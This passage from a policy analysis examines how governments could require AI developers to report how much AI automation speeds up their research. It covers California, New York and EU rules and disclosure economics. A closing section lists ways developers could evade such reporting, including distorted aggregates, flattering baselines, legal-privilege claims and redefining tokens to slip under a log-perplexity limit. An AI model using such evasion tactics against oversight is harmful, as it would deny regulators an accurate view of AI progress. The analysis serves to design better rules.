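Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations collect some of the data themselves, using standard protocols for staff surveys. Outside collection would have prevented the one-sided follow-up in Anthropic's February survey. Chan, Winter and colleagues go further and suggest embedding outsiders in some companies to audit or supervise research, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and banks.

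OpenAI's plan for a federal law would give much of the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. According to a summary quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models and develop standards for independent assessments of progress towards self-improvement, but it could not approve or block a release. That limit would weaken CAISI as a regulator but also give developers less reason to hide a high figure from it.

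### When a high figure brings new duties

Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation "for fear of government intervention". One way to prevent this is to base duties on something other than the speedup. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power, so reporting a lower speedup wouldn't exempt anyone. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest stricter reporting for companies that are either at the frontier of AI research capability or above some capability threshold. A company selling frontier models can hardly hide that it is at the frontier, but a threshold based on internal capability would again give companies a reason to understate.

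Officials could also use several indicators, so that a developer gains less by slanting any one of them. Suppose a reporting duty depends on three indicators, and each has an independent 10% chance of crossing its threshold by accident.

| The duty begins when | Indicators a developer must hold down to avoid it | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All three cross | 1 | 0.1% |
| Any two cross | 2 | 2.8% |
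| Any one crosses | 3 | 27% |

Requiring any two is a reasonable compromise, though real indicators tend to move together, which would make its false alarms more common than 2.8%.

Under Pachocki's November proposal, developers would agree on limits based on reported log-perplexity and other measures, and cross them only when they can monitor AI well enough. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), so lower is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* gives scores of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began answering long-standing mathematical questions. With such limits in place, a developer near one would have a reason to report a worse score than its model achieved.

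Log-perplexity is also a poor proxy for research speedup. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same because most of the progress between them came after pretraining. OpenAI attributes its steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and computing power, and only partly to automation.

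### Whether existing laws reach a speedup

California, New York and the European Union already have rules on how developers use models internally, but none of them names a research speedup.

| Rule | Closest duty | Who receives the details | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Regular summaries, normally quarterly, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | State emergency officials | Developers may redact them from published documents |
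| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar quarterly summaries | State officials | Developers may redact them from published documents |
| EU code of practice | A description of how a model has been used, including to develop other models | The EU's AI Office | Public summaries may omit commercially sensitive information |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by its harms, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, and fast research isn't one of them. California officials would learn of a speedup only if the developer used it to assess such a risk and then chose to include it in the summary. Anthropic's risk reports discuss the pace of research, so its summaries might too. A developer could comply fully without ever estimating its speedup. The law also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a developer that published a speedup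 of 1.2x in a risk report while privately estimating 1.9x.

California's treatment of trade secrets is better than a plain exemption. A developer that redacts a published document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the original for five years, so investigators could compare it with the published version.

The EU code binds only companies that sign it, and it ties each report to a model, although a speedup describes a whole company. Charnock and colleagues note that reports tied to releases can miss research that doesn't feed into a particular model. They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. But even their plan could leave officials without a speedup figure, because the four items they would put first cover monitoring of model behaviour, differences from public models, safety measures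 and human review of changes to training.

Illinois's SB 315 matters mainly as a model for Congress. OpenAI wants a similar federal framework that would override state laws on the same risks. Its plan addresses self-improvement separately, through CAISI's standards, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't expect the framework alone to cover it. If Congress overrode the state laws before those standards existed, officials could lose the quarterly summaries without gaining a speedup figure.

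### The case for leaving disclosure voluntary

Anthropic invited METR in and OpenAI published two detailed reports without any law requiring them to. A law written in 2026 might lock in a metric that is obsolete by 2027, and developers might publish only the minimum it requires.

Voluntary disclosure can even be excessive, as *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) showed for sellers who must pay to prove their quality. If a developer spends $5 million to prove its speedup, and the only effect is to move $50 million of investment to it from an equally productive rival, the developer gains but society is $5 million poorer.

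The usual reply is that a firm's disclosure also benefits people who don't pay for it. In *Forcing Firms to Talk*, Admati and Pfleiderer (2000) model firms that choose how precisely to disclose, where more precise disclosure costs more. The firms' values are related, so investors can use one firm's report to value another. Each firm ignores this benefit when choosing how precisely to disclose, and may rely on other firms' reports instead of publishing its own.

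Suppose publishing a speedup figure costs a developer $100 million and brings it $60 million, so it stays silent. The figure would also be worth $60 million to investors in its rivals, whose research uses similar methods, and $50 million to officials. The total benefit of $170 million exceeds the cost by $70 million, which society loses when the developer stays silent.

Admati and Pfleiderer found that requiring a minimum level of precision sometimes raises welfare, but not always. If publishing by a second developer would bring the same benefits but cost $250 million, forcing it to publish would cause a net loss of $80 million, and a rule covering both developers would do slightly more harm than good. Offering each developer $45 million to publish would persuade only the one with the lower cost. But officials would have to guess the right amount, and in Admati and Pfleiderer's model neither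 subsidies nor rules are always better. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest a subsidy of this kind, in which governments fund outside measurement.

Part of the developer's $100 million cost may be its rivals' gain, which economists would normally not count as a loss to society. In AI, however, that gain could be harmful if it speeds up a dangerous race. This strengthens the case for keeping the causes of a speedup confidential, but not for withholding them from officials. The public also benefits much more from knowing the multiple than it would from a similar disclosure in an ordinary industry, because the risks fall on people who own no shares. That benefit justifies compulsory reporting, provided the law keeps the causes confidential and someone checks the figures.

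### How developers could game each rule

A developer could bury its estimate in a long confidential report to an understaffed agency, then assure the public that regulators know everything. Industry aggregates can also hide a false figure. If three developers have speedups of 1.8x, 1.9x and 2.3x, the average is 2.0x. If the fastest developer falsely reports 1.7x, the average falls to 1.8x, and readers can't tell which developer lowered it. The agency would need to audit the individual figures before combining them.

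Even under a common definition, a developer can choose a flattering comparison. Suppose its research pace doubles in one year and then stays there. If it compares each year with the previous one, it reports 2x and then 1x, although its research is still twice as fast as it was before the doubling. A fixed baseline prevents this. A developer that wants to look slow could also leave its best unreleased model out of the calculation, so the definition has to cover internal models.

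A developer could keep an estimate from auditors by having its lawyers commission it and claiming legal privilege. METR's access to Anthropic did not cover privileged material. To get around this, the law could require the developer to produce an estimate for the auditor. Fines for false figures encourage developers to report ranges too wide to be wrong, such as 1x to 4x, so the rule should also require a central estimate.

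Developers can also move computing power to models that a trigger doesn't cover. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* identifies this risk in OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra. A trigger should therefore be based on all of a developer's research.

Developers could get around a limit on log-perplexity by changing how they divide text into tokens, because the score is an average per token. Suppose a model's total prediction error on a test passage is 1,900 units. If the developer divides the passage into 2,500 tokens, the score is 0.76. If it uses 2,000 longer tokens and the model predicts the passage equally well, the score is 0.95. Lower scores mean better prediction, so the first score would cross a limit of 0.8 and the second would not. Dividing the error by the number of characters instead would prevent this, but a developer could still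 stop pretraining just before the limit and improve the model by other means.
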